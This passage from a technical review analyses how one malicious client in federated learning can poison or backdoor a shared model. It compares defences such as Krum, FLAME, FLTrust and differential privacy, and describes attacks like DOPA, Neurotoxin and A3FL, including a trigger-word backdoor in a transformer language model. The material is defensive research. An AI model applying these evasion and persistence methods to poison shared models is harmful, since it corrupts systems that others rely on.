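| B² | Smallest error that can be guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 |
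| 4 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 7.9 | 10 |
| 8 | No guarantee |

B² can be 8 when only one honest client holds a class. Suppose nine of ten hospitals are honest, and the model has already learned the diseases that eight of them see. Those eight have gradients close to zero, while the ninth, which has the only cases of a rare disease, has a gradient of length g. The average honest gradient has length g/9, and the nine gradients have a mean squared length of g²/9. Their spread is g²/9 − g²/81 = 8g²/81, which is eight times the squared length of the average, so B² is 8 if G is negligible.

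For any number of clients n, the same calculation gives a B² of n − 2, so one insider is always exactly at the limit when only one honest client has a nonzero gradient. The other clients' updates do not show which of the two is malicious. Allouah and colleagues use a similar arrangement in their proof. Two groups of f clients have losses that favor different models, the remaining clients' losses are so flat that they hardly affect the result, and the server cannot distinguish the malicious group from the honest one.

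The theorem shows that some federations with a given B² can fail, but many others may still train well. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding a single class, and added between one and nine malicious clients that reversed the sign of their gradients. Four robust rules, all combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. One insider among 11 clients is 9%, well below that level. In a regression task where each of seven honest clients held one data point, training still succeeded with three malicious clients.

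Sign reversal is a crude attack, and these tests measured overall training loss and accuracy. An insider that targeted one client's class would be closer to the worst case in the proof. Existing rules also have a larger κ than the best possible rule, so their guarantees stop holding at smaller values of B².

### When the plain average is the safer rule

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that a server is better off averaging than using a robust rule when malicious clients only change labels and honest clients' data differ enough. In that case, the robust rule does more harm than the attack it guards against. The malicious clients in their proof may mislabel any fraction of their examples but must otherwise train as instructed. An insider that flips the labels of its own shard without enlarging its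 update meets these conditions.

In the proof, each honest client's gradient lies within a distance ξ of the average honest gradient, and each poisoned client's lies within a distance A. If a fraction δ of the clients is poisoned, the plain average of all the gradients differs from the average honest gradient by at most δA. Peng and colleagues prove that A is bounded for a simple classifier and find in experiments that it is bounded for neural networks too.

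The error of a robust rule depends instead on ξ, because the rule is designed to find the typical client. The error can be about as large as ξ even when very few clients are malicious. In the example with 50 clients at +1 and 50 at −1, ξ is 1. An insider that poisons its labels and sends +1 shifts the plain average by 1/101, while the median is off by 1. Discarding extreme updates does not help, because the insider's update is no more extreme than an honest one.

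The plain average loses this advantage if the insider can tamper with the update it sends. In this example, the insider would have to send more than 101 to make the plain average worse than the median, which is easy under model replacement. Capping the length of updates limits A again, so capping and then averaging keeps much of the benefit. This explanation fits the good results for centred clipping and the plain average's lead over Krum and both medians under the mimic attack.

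Peng and colleagues find the same advantage for plain averaging in experiments with up to 10% of clients poisoned. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already found plain averaging robust on phones, though with at most 0.1% of clients malicious and without a theory to explain it. Peng and colleagues have every client report after a single training step, which leaves out the drift that builds up when clients make several passes over uneven data.

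Their definition of success also leaves out the attack that matters most when the insider's data are skewed. They bound the average loss over the honest clients' data, as do Karimireddy and colleagues and Allouah and colleagues. If the insider holds every example of a class, the honest data contain none of that class. Plain averaging can then be optimal by this measure even though the model learns whatever false label the insider gives the whole class.

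### Filters that score each update

Other defences give each update a score and remove or shrink those that look malicious. Three of them appear in most recent tests.

FLTrust scores each update by its cosine similarity to an update that the server computes on its own clean data. The score is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. FLTrust drops updates with negative scores, rescales the others to the length of the server's update and weights them by their scores.

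Whether this protects hospital E depends on the server's data. If the data include the rare disease, the server's update might be (4, 2), and E scores 0.45 while B scores 0.89. If they don't, the server's update might be (5, −1), in which case E scores −0.20 and FLTrust drops its update. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, call it unrealistic to expect the server's data to reflect the data of all the clients.

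FoolsGold penalises clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction, because it assumes that colluding attackers send similar updates. A lone insider has no colluders, so this penalty can miss it. Honest clients with the same class mix also send similar updates, so when data are skewed, FoolsGold can mistake them for colluders.

FLAME groups the updates by direction and keeps the largest group, which it treats as honest. It then shortens long updates and adds noise. An honest client with an unusual class mix falls outside the largest group for the same reason that Krum and the median ignore its update.

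### One insider among ten updates

*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has the most relevant measurements for a single insider. It simulated 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and one malicious client planted a pixel-pattern backdoor over 200 rounds. The table shows how often two filters caught the malicious client's updates and how often they rejected an honest one. One of the filters is Multi-Krum, the version of Krum that keeps several updates.

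| Data | Alpha | Multi-Krum: insider caught | Multi-Krum: honest rejected | FLAME: insider caught | FLAME: honest rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 93.5% | 34.1% | 99.0% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 57.5% | 38.1% | 62.0% | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 98.0% | 22.4% | 97.0% | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 2.0% | 33.1% | 5.0% | 32.8% |
| Handwritten characters | 0.9 | 100% | 22.2% | 100% | 22.0% |
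| Handwritten characters | 0.3 | 9.0% | 32.3% | 9.0% | 32.1% |

Judging by its detection rates, Multi-Krum appears to reject a fixed number of the ten updates, four on CIFAR-10 and three on the other datasets. Rejecting three at random would catch the insider 30% of the time. At alpha 0.3, Multi-Krum caught it only 2% of the time on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), so the insider's update looked more ordinary than most honest ones. At alpha 0.6, detection was still above 95% on CIFAR-100 and the characters, so most of the drop came between 0.6 and 0.3.

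Li and colleagues examined the updates to see why. On CIFAR-10 at alpha 0.3, the malicious client's updates were slightly shorter than most honest ones, and their direction was not unusual. Honest clients with long and variable updates were most likely to be misjudged. Some of these clients had both a lot of data and a very uneven class mix.

On CIFAR-10 at alpha 0.3, Multi-Krum and FLAME rejected about 60% of the malicious updates, but the ones they accepted were enough to implant the backdoor. Its success rate was 90% under Multi-Krum and 89% under FLAME. FoolsGold did no better than chance on CIFAR-10 and flagged no clients on CIFAR-100, as expected from its design when there is only one attacker.

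The percentages move in steps of half a point, which suggests that the insider took part in all 200 rounds. Under random selection, it would join about 20 of them. The ratio of false alarms to correct rejections would then be higher, because Multi-Krum rejects a fixed number of updates each round whether or not an attacker is present. Over 100 rounds on CIFAR-100 at alpha 0.9, Multi-Krum would reject 300 updates, and only about ten of them would be the insider's.

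Li and colleagues' own method tests each client's model separately instead of comparing clients with one another. Before each round, the server trains the shared model to give a fixed answer to images that carry a hidden mark. An attacker who plants a different backdoor tends to erase this behaviour, while honest training mostly preserves it. The server rejects any client whose model gives the expected answer on less than 5% of the marked images. At every level of skew, this caught the insider at least 98% of the time and rejected at most 9.6% of honest updates.

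Skew still has some effect, because an honest client's training on very lopsided data also tends to erase the mark. Raising the threshold from 1% to 20% increased the share of honest clients rejected from 1.3% to 13.9%. The method also depends on the collision between two backdoors, so it may not detect an insider that relabels a class without planting a trigger.

### What false alarms cost

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) compared eight defences in *FedSurrogate*, with 20 clients that all trained in every round. Four clients were malicious, and alpha was 0.5. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results for attacks in which each malicious client planted the full trigger. FedGrad flags clients by the gradients of the model's last layer, and Snowball keeps a small set of updates that agree with one another.

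| Defence | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients flagged | Main-task accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | – | – | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| FoolsGold | 62.0% | 42.1% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |
| FedGrad | 100% | 71.5% | 80.9% | 0.9% |
| Snowball | 100% | 87.6% | 69.9% | 5.0% |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% | 87.9% | 1.6% |

Of the 16 honest clients, FLAME discards about five in a typical round and Snowball discards 14. Snowball might have done better with its warm-up stage, which the researchers left out to fit the method into 100 rounds. FLAME's accuracy falls further below that of plain averaging as skew grows. The gap was 7 points here, compared with 3 points when the data were even.

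An average rejection rate does not show whether the same clients are rejected each round. If FLAME rejected a different five clients each time, every honest client would still contribute to about two thirds of the rounds. If it rejected the same five every time, the model would lose whatever it could learn only from their data. Both cases give the same percentage in the table, and main-task accuracy may not distinguish them if the lost classes are rare. A hospital choosing a defence would need the rejection rate for each client and the accuracy for each class.

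FedSurrogate lowers false alarms in two steps. It first compares clients only on the few layers where their updates disagree most, since a backdoor tends to concentrate there. It then rechecks the suspects using their behaviour over several rounds and clears some of them. For those still suspected, the server replaces the suspect layers with those of a similar trusted client and gives the result a weight of 0.3. This keeps part of a wrongly flagged client's update, but if that client is the only one with some kind of data, the layers that make its update distinctive are the most likely to be replaced.

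Abacha and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 45% and found that the defence worked up to 35%. They did not test a case with only one malicious client, which would be 5% of this federation.

### Comparing like with like

Several researchers try to account for clients' class mix before judging their updates. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BoBa*, attribute false alarms to filters that mistake a new data distribution for an attack. Their server uses each client's update to estimate which classes the client holds, then places the client in several overlapping groups with similar data. It compares clients only within these groups and combines the results. The researchers report attack success below 0.1%.

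The server estimates each client's class mix using the same connection between updates and class mix that lets an insider infer the federation's overall mix. This gives the server part of what federated learning was meant to keep private. The grouping also needs clients with similar data. Hospital E has no true peers, so the method has to compare it with hospitals that share only its more common diseases.

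Gangwal and colleagues instead compare each client with its own past. Their server lowers a client's trust score when its update differs sharply in direction or length from its previous one, and drops the client if the direction reverses. An honest client with unusual data can pass this test because its updates stay similar from round to round. They tested only untargeted attacks, in which the malicious updates varied erratically. An insider that relabels one class and trains as instructed would probably be as consistent as hospital E.

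### Secure aggregation hides the evidence

Every rule and filter above except plain averaging needs the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides to protect the clients' data. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

In the hospital example, C and E want to send 1 and 10 for parameter 2. If they agree on 37, C sends 38 and E sends −27. The server can add the two messages to get 11, but it can't tell from them that E's value was the large one. Real systems do this for every pair of clients and every parameter, and must also handle clients that drop out halfway.

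The server can still compute FedAvg from the total, but it cannot find the median value, measure the distance between two updates or score the direction of a client's update. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, FLTrust, FoolsGold and FLAME therefore all need additional cryptography when the server sees only the total. Li and colleagues likewise assume that the server sees every client's model. A cap on update length is easier to combine with secrecy, because a client can prove that its update is short enough without revealing it.

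Bucketing is a partial solution. The server could run secure aggregation within each bucket and take the median of the bucket averages, without seeing any single client's update. With 100 clients in ten buckets of ten, one insider would corrupt one bucket, so 10% of the median's inputs would be malicious instead of 1%. If that bucket looked suspicious, the server would have to discard the nine honest updates along with the insider's, or accept all ten.

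## Backdoors planted by one client that takes part rarely

After the server accepts a backdoored update, honest clients keep training the model, and their updates gradually erase the backdoor. A malicious hospital that trains in every round can renew the backdoor each time. An insider among 100 clients may wait ten rounds or more before it trains again, and a malicious phone may never train again.

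### Why a backdoor fades

Honest training erases a backdoor in two ways. Some honest clients may hold correctly labeled inputs with the backdoor feature, such as green cars, and training on these directly corrects the false label. If the trigger is a pattern that only the attacker uses, honest clients have no examples that correct the backdoor directly, but it still fades because they keep changing the parameters it shares with the ordinary classes.

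A rough model shows how fading and participation interact. Suppose each appearance by the insider adds an amount u to the backdoor's strength, and each round removes a fraction r of the strength so far. If the insider joins a round with probability q, the average strength levels off where gains and losses balance:

$$\bar{b} = \frac{q\,u}{r}$$

With q and r both at 0.1, the average is u, the effect of one appearance. Cutting r to 0.01 raises it to 10u, the same as joining every round with r at 0.1. A lower r also preserves more of the backdoor between appearances. At r = 0.1, 35% remains after ten rounds and 4% after 30, compared with 90% and 74% at r = 0.01. Real backdoors do not fade at a constant rate, but the formula shows that an attacker can try to make each update add more or fade more slowly. The attacker can also look for a trigger that needs less strength to work.

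How fast the backdoor fades depends partly on which classes the other clients hold. *Chameleon* (Dai and Li, 2023) presents an attack that adapts to "peer images", the honest clients' pictures from the classes involved in the backdoor. Suppose the insider puts a trigger on pictures of cars and labels them as birds. Honest clients' cars resemble the poisoned pictures, so training on them pushes the model back towards labelling those pictures "car", and the backdoor fades faster. Training on honest clients' birds strengthens the link between bird-like features and the label "bird", which makes the backdoor last longer if the model represents the poisoned cars much as it represents birds. Chameleon therefore trains the insider's copy of the model to bring those representations closer together.

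Label skew makes this process uneven from round to round. With 100 clients and alpha 0.1, a class is about as concentrated as if ten clients held it in equal shares, and about a third of ten-client rounds would include none of those ten. At alpha 0.9, the equivalent number is 48 clients, and only about one round in 1,000 would include none of them. Under extreme skew, the car backdoor could persist for several rounds with little to counteract it, then lose most of its strength when a client with many cars takes part. Skew also makes honest updates larger, so they probably do more accidental damage to any backdoor. The formula does not show which effect is larger.

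### Parameters that honest clients seldom change

Neurotoxin, a 2022 attack, tries to make a backdoor fade more slowly by placing it in parameters that honest clients barely change. If honest training moves one parameter by 0.5 per round and another by 0.001, a change the insider makes to the second will last much longer. Uneven data could weaken the attack, because a parameter that hardly moves in most rounds may move a lot when the server picks the only client with a certain class.

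The attack depends heavily on the attacker taking part repeatedly. In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) reran it with 100 clients, ten per round, and let the attacker act during 50 rounds. Under plain averaging, the attack success rate was 0.8% with one malicious client and 63.5% with ten. They note that the attacker in the original Neurotoxin experiments took part in 40 consecutive rounds, while theirs took part fewer than ten times.

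*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 95% success rate for Neurotoxin without a defence, probably with 50 of the 200 clients malicious. In the same comparison, Chameleon reached 97% without a defence and at least 95% under each of the six defences tested. These results are weak evidence about a lone insider, since Neurotoxin also does very well in this comparison.

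### Concentrating on a few layers

A backdoor may depend on only a few of a neural network's layers. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, identified these layers by swapping layers between a clean copy of a model and a backdoored one. In a small five-layer network, moving a single layer into the clean copy was enough to transfer the backdoor. In ResNet18, a common image network, the backdoor depended on about 9% of the layers when the trigger was a pixel pattern, but 41% when the trigger varied from image to image.

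Changing only those layers keeps the attacker's update closer to the honest ones, which mainly helps it get past the server's filter and does little to slow the backdoor's fading afterwards. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, with one malicious client in every round, the attack averaged 90% success under Multi-Krum, compared with 4% for an ordinary pixel-pattern backdoor. Its success depended on which layers were poisoned. When the attackers poisoned the same number of other layers on evenly split data, FLAME still accepted 98.5% of their updates, but attack success fell from 90% to 46% on ResNet18 and from 84% to 3% on another network.

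Ten of the 100 clients in those tests were malicious, and the attack relied partly on having several of them. They averaged the clean models they had each trained and used the result to make their updates look typical. The server accepted 93% of their updates on the uneven data with this step and 66% without it. A lone insider can't do this averaging because it has only its own clean model.

When Zhuang and colleagues reduced the share of malicious clients to 2%, with one attack every five rounds, the backdoor still worked against FLAME and Multi-Krum. It failed with 1%, a single insider, and one attack every ten rounds. The researchers suggest that averaging with the honest updates neutralised it. In the rough model above, halving how often the attacker takes part halves the backdoor's average strength, which could leave it too weak to work. The insider also attacked at regular intervals,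 so random selection, with its long gaps, would probably have made the attack harder still.

### Fitting the trigger to the model

Neurotoxin and layer poisoning can use any trigger, such as a plain square. A3FL, an attack from 2023, instead searches for a trigger that the current model already tends to misclassify, and accounts for how honest training is likely to change the model. The backdoor then depends less on changes to the parameters, so the attacker needs a shorter update and a cap on update length is less effective.

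Wang and colleagues propose a related attack, EDBA, which searches for a trigger that changes the model's output as much as possible. This is meant to keep the backdoor separate from the ordinary task, so that honest training disturbs it less. They had 200 clients, ten per round, and one malicious client that took part in every tenth round for 200 rounds, twice as often as random selection would pick it on average. Attack success was 95.7% on CIFAR-10 at alpha 0.5 and 90.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, at alpha 0.01. Their tests against defences used 25% malicious clients.

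In a separate durability test under FLAME, the malicious clients left after 400 rounds. EDBA's success stayed high for more than 1,000 further rounds, while the success of Neurotoxin and of a plain pixel pattern gradually declined.

### One insider with about five turns

Qin and colleagues' DOPA (Divergent Optimization Path Attack) comes closest to the case of a single insider that takes part rarely. The insider, which does not know the server's defence, makes several copies of the shared model, trains them on different parts of its data and at different learning rates, and looks for one trigger that works on all of them. Such a trigger should keep working after honest clients have changed the shared model in ways the insider cannot see. The insider then trains on its own images with the trigger added and the false label attached, and sends the resulting update without enlarging it.

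The copies only loosely represent the other clients. Qin and colleagues show that higher learning rates and greater label skew both increase the variance of client updates. In their analysis, the variance of one training step is η²C, where η is the learning rate and C measures the noise from sampling the data, so doubling the rate quadruples the variance. But a copy that trains at a higher learning rate on the insider's classes mostly moves further in similar directions, while a client with other classes moves in different directions.

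In the main experiments, 100 clients trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and the server picked ten at random per round. One client was malicious and attacked only in the first 50 rounds, during which it would be picked five times on average. The trigger was a 5-by-5-pixel patch in the top left corner, about 2% of the image. The table shows the average success of the A3FL and DOPA attacks over the ten rounds after the client stopped attacking.

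| Server's rule | A3FL, alpha 0.9 | A3FL, alpha 0.1 | DOPA, alpha 0.9 | DOPA, alpha 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.2% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Length cap of 1 | 99.2% | 13.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 11.2% | 70.6% | 42.8% | 46.9% |
| Median | 13.4% | 1.3% | 99.9% | 76.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 23.2% | 1.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric median | 27.7% | 1.7% | 100% | 100% |
| FLTrust | 25.3% | 2.6% | 46.0% | 37.9% |
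| FoolsGold | 88.7% | 36.6% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 8.1% | 11.8% | 99.1% | 100% |

Under plain averaging, extreme skew made A3FL almost ineffective but made no difference to DOPA. Only Krum and FLTrust kept DOPA's success rate below 50%, and they did so at both levels of skew. A cap ten times tighter, tested only at alpha 0.9, reduced the success rate to 23.7% for A3FL and 90.6% for DOPA. At alpha 0.9, one client using DOPA matched or beat five clients using A3FL under every rule except FLTrust.

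The attack was also hard to notice from main-task accuracy, which changed by no more than 0.2 points under most rules over the 50 rounds at alpha 0.9. The largest drop, 3.5 points, came when the server added noise for differential privacy.

All the attack runs used a single random seed. This matters more here than in most experiments because the seed normally determines when the server picks the insider and which classes the insider holds. Over 50 rounds, a lone insider has an 84% chance of being picked between two and seven times, and Zawad and colleagues found that attack success varies widely with the attackers' mix of classes. A3FL's fall from 99.2% to 17.0% may therefore be partly due to an unfavorable mix of classes in the insider's data.

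Krum's results are especially sensitive to chance. Krum keeps only one update, so the shared model becomes the insider's own model whenever Krum picks the insider's update. Qin and colleagues attribute A3FL's jump from 11% to 71% under Krum to the wider spread of honest updates at alpha 0.1, but the same jump could occur if Krum happened to pick the insider's update just once, late in the window.

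### A trigger that works without the insider

The DOPA paper applied a separately optimised trigger to a clean ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging to 92.2% accuracy. The trigger produced the attacker's label 50.4% of the time, even though no client had poisoned the model. In some runs with Krum, the server rejected all of the insider's updates, yet the trigger still worked on 40% to 50% of images.

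Krum and FLTrust, the two best defences in the table, may have blocked the backdoor completely. DOPA's success rate was 43% to 47% under Krum and 38% to 46% under FLTrust, about what the trigger might achieve with no insider in the federation. Under the other rules, the insider's influence on training accounts for roughly the difference between 50% and 100% success.

The result also narrows the practical threat, because an attacker who can add the patch to images and has a copy of the model can look for a pattern that fools the model without joining the training. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger is unlikely to appear in real inputs unless the attacker controls them. A natural trigger, such as a car's colour, avoids this problem, but an attacker cannot optimise it in the same way.

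Changing the dataset or the network altered the ranking of the defences. The next table gives DOPA's success with one malicious client at alpha 0.9. VGG16 is an older and much larger image network.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100% | 78.0% | 100% |
| Krum | 42.8% | 0.9% | 98.5% |
| Median | 99.9% | 20.3% | 99.6% |
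| FLTrust | 46.0% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| FLAME | 99.1% | 1.7% | 100% |

The order of FLTrust and FLAME reversed between the first two columns, and none of the defences stopped the attack on VGG16. Krum's 0.9% on Tiny-ImageNet fits the explanation above, because the trigger did not transfer to clean models on that dataset. An operator could not safely choose a defence based on one column alone.

### How long DOPA's backdoor lasted

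Qin and colleagues also followed the model for 2,000 rounds, with the insider active only in the first 50. Attack success stayed close to 100% for all 2,000 rounds under FoolsGold and the geometric median, and the backdoor remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under trimmed mean. A3FL and Neurotoxin faded quickly even with more malicious clients. When the researchers removed the component that keeps the trigger's pixel values moderate, the backdoor collapsed after about 1,000 rounds under trimmed mean and about 300 under differential privacy. Removing the search across simulated copies left almost no attack success under any of the three defences tested.

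These long lifetimes depend partly on when the attack began. Every run started from a clean model that had finished most of its training, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoors also lasted longest at that stage. A federation that starts from scratch would probably erase an early backdoor faster, but the insider could wait until later in training. A fixed 50-round window might not give it that chance, but a real insider has no such limit.

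The evidence for DOPA comes from its designers, who tested it on two image datasets. They reran A3FL and Neurotoxin in the same code and searched for good settings for each, which makes the comparison fairer. Tests of DOPA by an independent team, using several seeds and several insider shards, would be stronger evidence.

### One client that knows every other update

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask how few malicious clients can break a defence under the worst conditions for the server. Their attacker knows the server's rule, its settings and every honest update in the round before sending its own. A real insider would not know all this, but a defence that withstands this attacker should also withstand a weaker one. They simulated 20 clients, so one malicious client made up 5% of the federation. A federation of that size is more like a consortium than a phone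 service.

Their theory classifies attacks by δ, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. Filters and robust rules work best when δ is large. Fine-tuning, in which the server trains the finished model further on a small clean dataset, works best when δ is small, because it can undo a weak backdoor without changing the model much. If a filter stops every attack with δ above 3 and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with δ below 2, an attacker can aim for 2.5. The researchers conjecture that some pairs of defences leave no such gap.

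The table shows the smallest number of malicious clients that broke each defence on evenly split CIFAR-10 data, first with the defence alone and then with fine-tuning added. Multi-Metrics is a filter that combines three distance measures, and median of means takes the median of group averages, as in bucketing. The last two columns describe the combined defence, using results for eight malicious clients where no number up to eight broke it.

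| Defence | Alone | With fine-tuning | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | none up to 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | none up to 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | none up to 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Length cap | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

One client could plant a backdoor despite Krum, a length cap or fine-tuning alone, with success rates of 97%, 90% and 87% respectively. To beat Krum, the attacker mixes its update with the honest average until Krum accepts it, so it must be able to see the honest updates. To beat the cap, it only has to send an update of exactly the permitted length.

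Fenaux and colleagues emphasise the three combinations that held against eight malicious clients. Against a lone insider, the length cap with fine-tuning may be the better choice. It took four malicious clients to break, kept the highest accuracy in the table, and is easier to combine with secure aggregation. The three stronger combinations reached 75% to 80% accuracy, compared with 83% for an undefended model with one malicious client.

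The researchers repeated the test for the three strongest combinations on uneven data, at alpha 0.5. One attacking client was again enough to defeat Krum alone, and two were enough to defeat Multi-Metrics, instead of four. All three combinations withstood eight attacking clients, with attack success between 13% and 38% and accuracy between 70% and 74%. The researchers did not report results for the length cap with fine-tuning on uneven data.

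The researchers use a generous standard for saying a defence "held", since they count any attack success below 50% as a successful defence. At 38%, more than a third of triggered images still get the attacker's label. None of the combinations would meet the 10% standard that Zhuang and colleagues use for ten classes. Part of the remaining attack success may be ordinary misclassification, but the tables do not separate the two.

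Fine-tuning could also make the model forget a rare disease if the server's data lacked it, as could happen with FLTrust. In the experiment, the server used 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training set and slightly less than one client's share, drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. The researchers reported overall accuracy, not accuracy for each class.

Their broader claim that every defence of a single kind can be broken rests partly on prediction. They designed attacks against 13 existing defences but ran them against only some, leaving out four recent filters that they expected to fail in the same way. Experiments on two small image datasets support their conjecture about overlapping defences, but they have not proved it. They also did not test DOPA or A3FL, whose optimised triggers need smaller changes to the model and would therefore be the hardest test of fine-tuning.

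When an insider takes part rarely, honest training between its turns probably acts like mild fine-tuning. The insider has to get an update past the filter that is strong enough for the backdoor to survive this training. An insider that takes part in every round can send weaker updates. This may be why layer poisoning, which keeps updates inconspicuous, failed with one attack every ten rounds. DOPA avoids this trade-off between strength and stealth to some extent by starting from a trigger that already partly works on the model.

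### Backdoors in language models

Wang and colleagues tested a single-client attack on a pre-trained transformer language model, which they tuned to predict the star ratings of restaurant and business reviews. They split the data evenly among the clients. The malicious client took part once every ten rounds during the first 100 rounds. It replaced words in some of its reviews with rare trigger words and gave those reviews the attacker's chosen label. The attack's success rate reached almost 100% after a few malicious updates, and the backdoor persisted after the client left. Because the data were split evenly, the experiment did not test the effect of label skew, and the fixed schedule again favoured the attacker.

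Rating reviews is a much narrower task than generating text. An attacker might want a chat model to make a particular false claim or write insecure code, and a success rate measured on star ratings does not show whether that would work. The earlier next-word experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues come closer to text generation, but they used a small model that predates today's large language models.

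When clients tune a large model in a federation, they often train only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leave the original model fixed. This could make Neurotoxin's idea harder to apply, because all the honest clients train the same few parameters. But tuning usually takes fewer rounds, which could help the insider by giving the backdoor less time to fade. Zhuang and colleagues found that the layers a backdoor depends on are in different places in language models than in image models. The final layer, usually critical in image models, was not critical in two text classifiers. They left for future work the question of which parts of an adapter matter.

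## Guarantees that limit any one client, whatever its data

Filters and robust rules are meant to detect malicious updates, which is hard when an honest client with unusual data could send the same update. A different approach limits how much any single client can change the result of training, whether or not that client is honest. The limit holds for every class mix and every attack, including new ones.

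### Client-level differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure, first meant to hide whether one person's data went into it. Here the procedure M is a whole training run, and its output is the final model. M satisfies client-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two federations D and D′ that differ by one client, and any set E of possible final models,

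$$\Pr[M(D') \in E] \ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D) \in E] + \delta$$

The privacy budget ε limits how far one client can shift the odds, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, describe the usual way to achieve this. In each round the server applies norm-bounding with a cap of S, adds random noise to the total of the capped updates and divides by the number of clients in the round, m:

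$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_k \text{Clip}(\Delta_k, S) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 S^2)\Big)$$

The noise has to be large enough to prove a limit on any one client's influence. Suppose the cap S is 1 and the honest clients' capped updates to one parameter add up to 10. An insider pushing as hard as the cap allows raises the total to 11. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3.7, the server could easily get 9 or 13 in either case, so the insider changes the likely results only a little. For a single round, that much noise gives an ε of 1 at a δ of 0.00001. Over more rounds ε grows, though by less if the server picks clients at random.

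The proof does not depend on the insider's class mix. The mix affects the direction of the insider's update, but the cap limits the update's length in every direction and the noise has the same spread in every direction. The proof does not depend on the honest clients' data either, whereas the breakdown point of a robust rule depends on how much honest clients differ. The server has to weight clients equally, as in the formula, or limit their weights, because otherwise an insider could claim more data and gain more influence than the cap is meant to allow.

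### What the inequality allows an insider

Let E be the set of models that classify most aeroplanes as trucks, and suppose a federation without the insider would produce such a model 5% of the time. At ε = 1, adding the insider can raise that probability to at most e × 5% = 13.6%, plus δ. At ε = 8, the same calculation gives 14,900%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%. Applying the inequality to the opposite outcome, that the model does not make this mistake, lowers the limit to 99.97%, which is still too high to be useful.

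The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of clients. If one client can multiply a probability by e^ε, k clients can multiply it by e^(kε), and δ grows as well. Leaving out δ, the table gives the highest probability the inequality allows for an outcome that starts at 5%. A dash means the calculation exceeds 100%.

| ε | 1 malicious client | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 13.6% |
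| 0.5 | 8.2% | 13.6% | 60.9% | – |
| 1 | 13.6% | 36.9% | – | – |
| 2 | 36.9% | – | – | – |
| 8 | – | – | – | – |

These figures compare a federation that includes the insider with one that lacks it. An operator may instead want to compare an insider with the honest client it replaced. If the definition counts only adding or removing a client, removing the honest client and adding the insider are two changes, so the column for two malicious clients applies.

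The same inequality covers the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as attack success rate, over repeated training runs. The limit therefore depends on how well the attack works without the insider. Qin and colleagues' optimised trigger succeeded against a clean model about half the time, and from there even ε = 1 allows an average success rate of up to 82%.

Xie and colleagues name Google's Gboard and Apple's Siri as deployments of differentially private federated learning but do not give the ε of either. Without ε, readers can infer little about a service's resistance to an insider from its use of differential privacy, because an ε that is acceptable for privacy may be far too large to rule out an attack.

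### From a privacy budget to a certificate

A certificate is a proof that a particular prediction would stay the same if up to a given number of clients were malicious. Xie and colleagues derive one from the privacy guarantee. For an input x, let F_A be the average confidence in the top class over many training runs, and F_B the average confidence in the runner-up. One malicious client can lower the first to no less than e^(−ε)(F_A − δ) and raise the second to no more than e^ε F_B + δ. The top class therefore stays on top if

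$$F_A > e^{2\varepsilon} F_B + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

For several malicious clients, the prediction is safe as long as their number is below

$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

Their digit experiments had 200 clients, with 20 in each round, and δ was 0.0029. At ε = 0.63, a prediction with confidences of 90% and 10% has a K of 1.7, so it is safe against one malicious client. With 99% and 1%, K is 3.4 and the prediction is safe against three. Even complete certainty gives a K of only 4.5, which matches the largest number they report certifying at this ε, about four clients, or 2% of the federation. At ε = 8 and the same δ, no prediction could be certified against even one malicious client, because the δ term alone would exceed 1.

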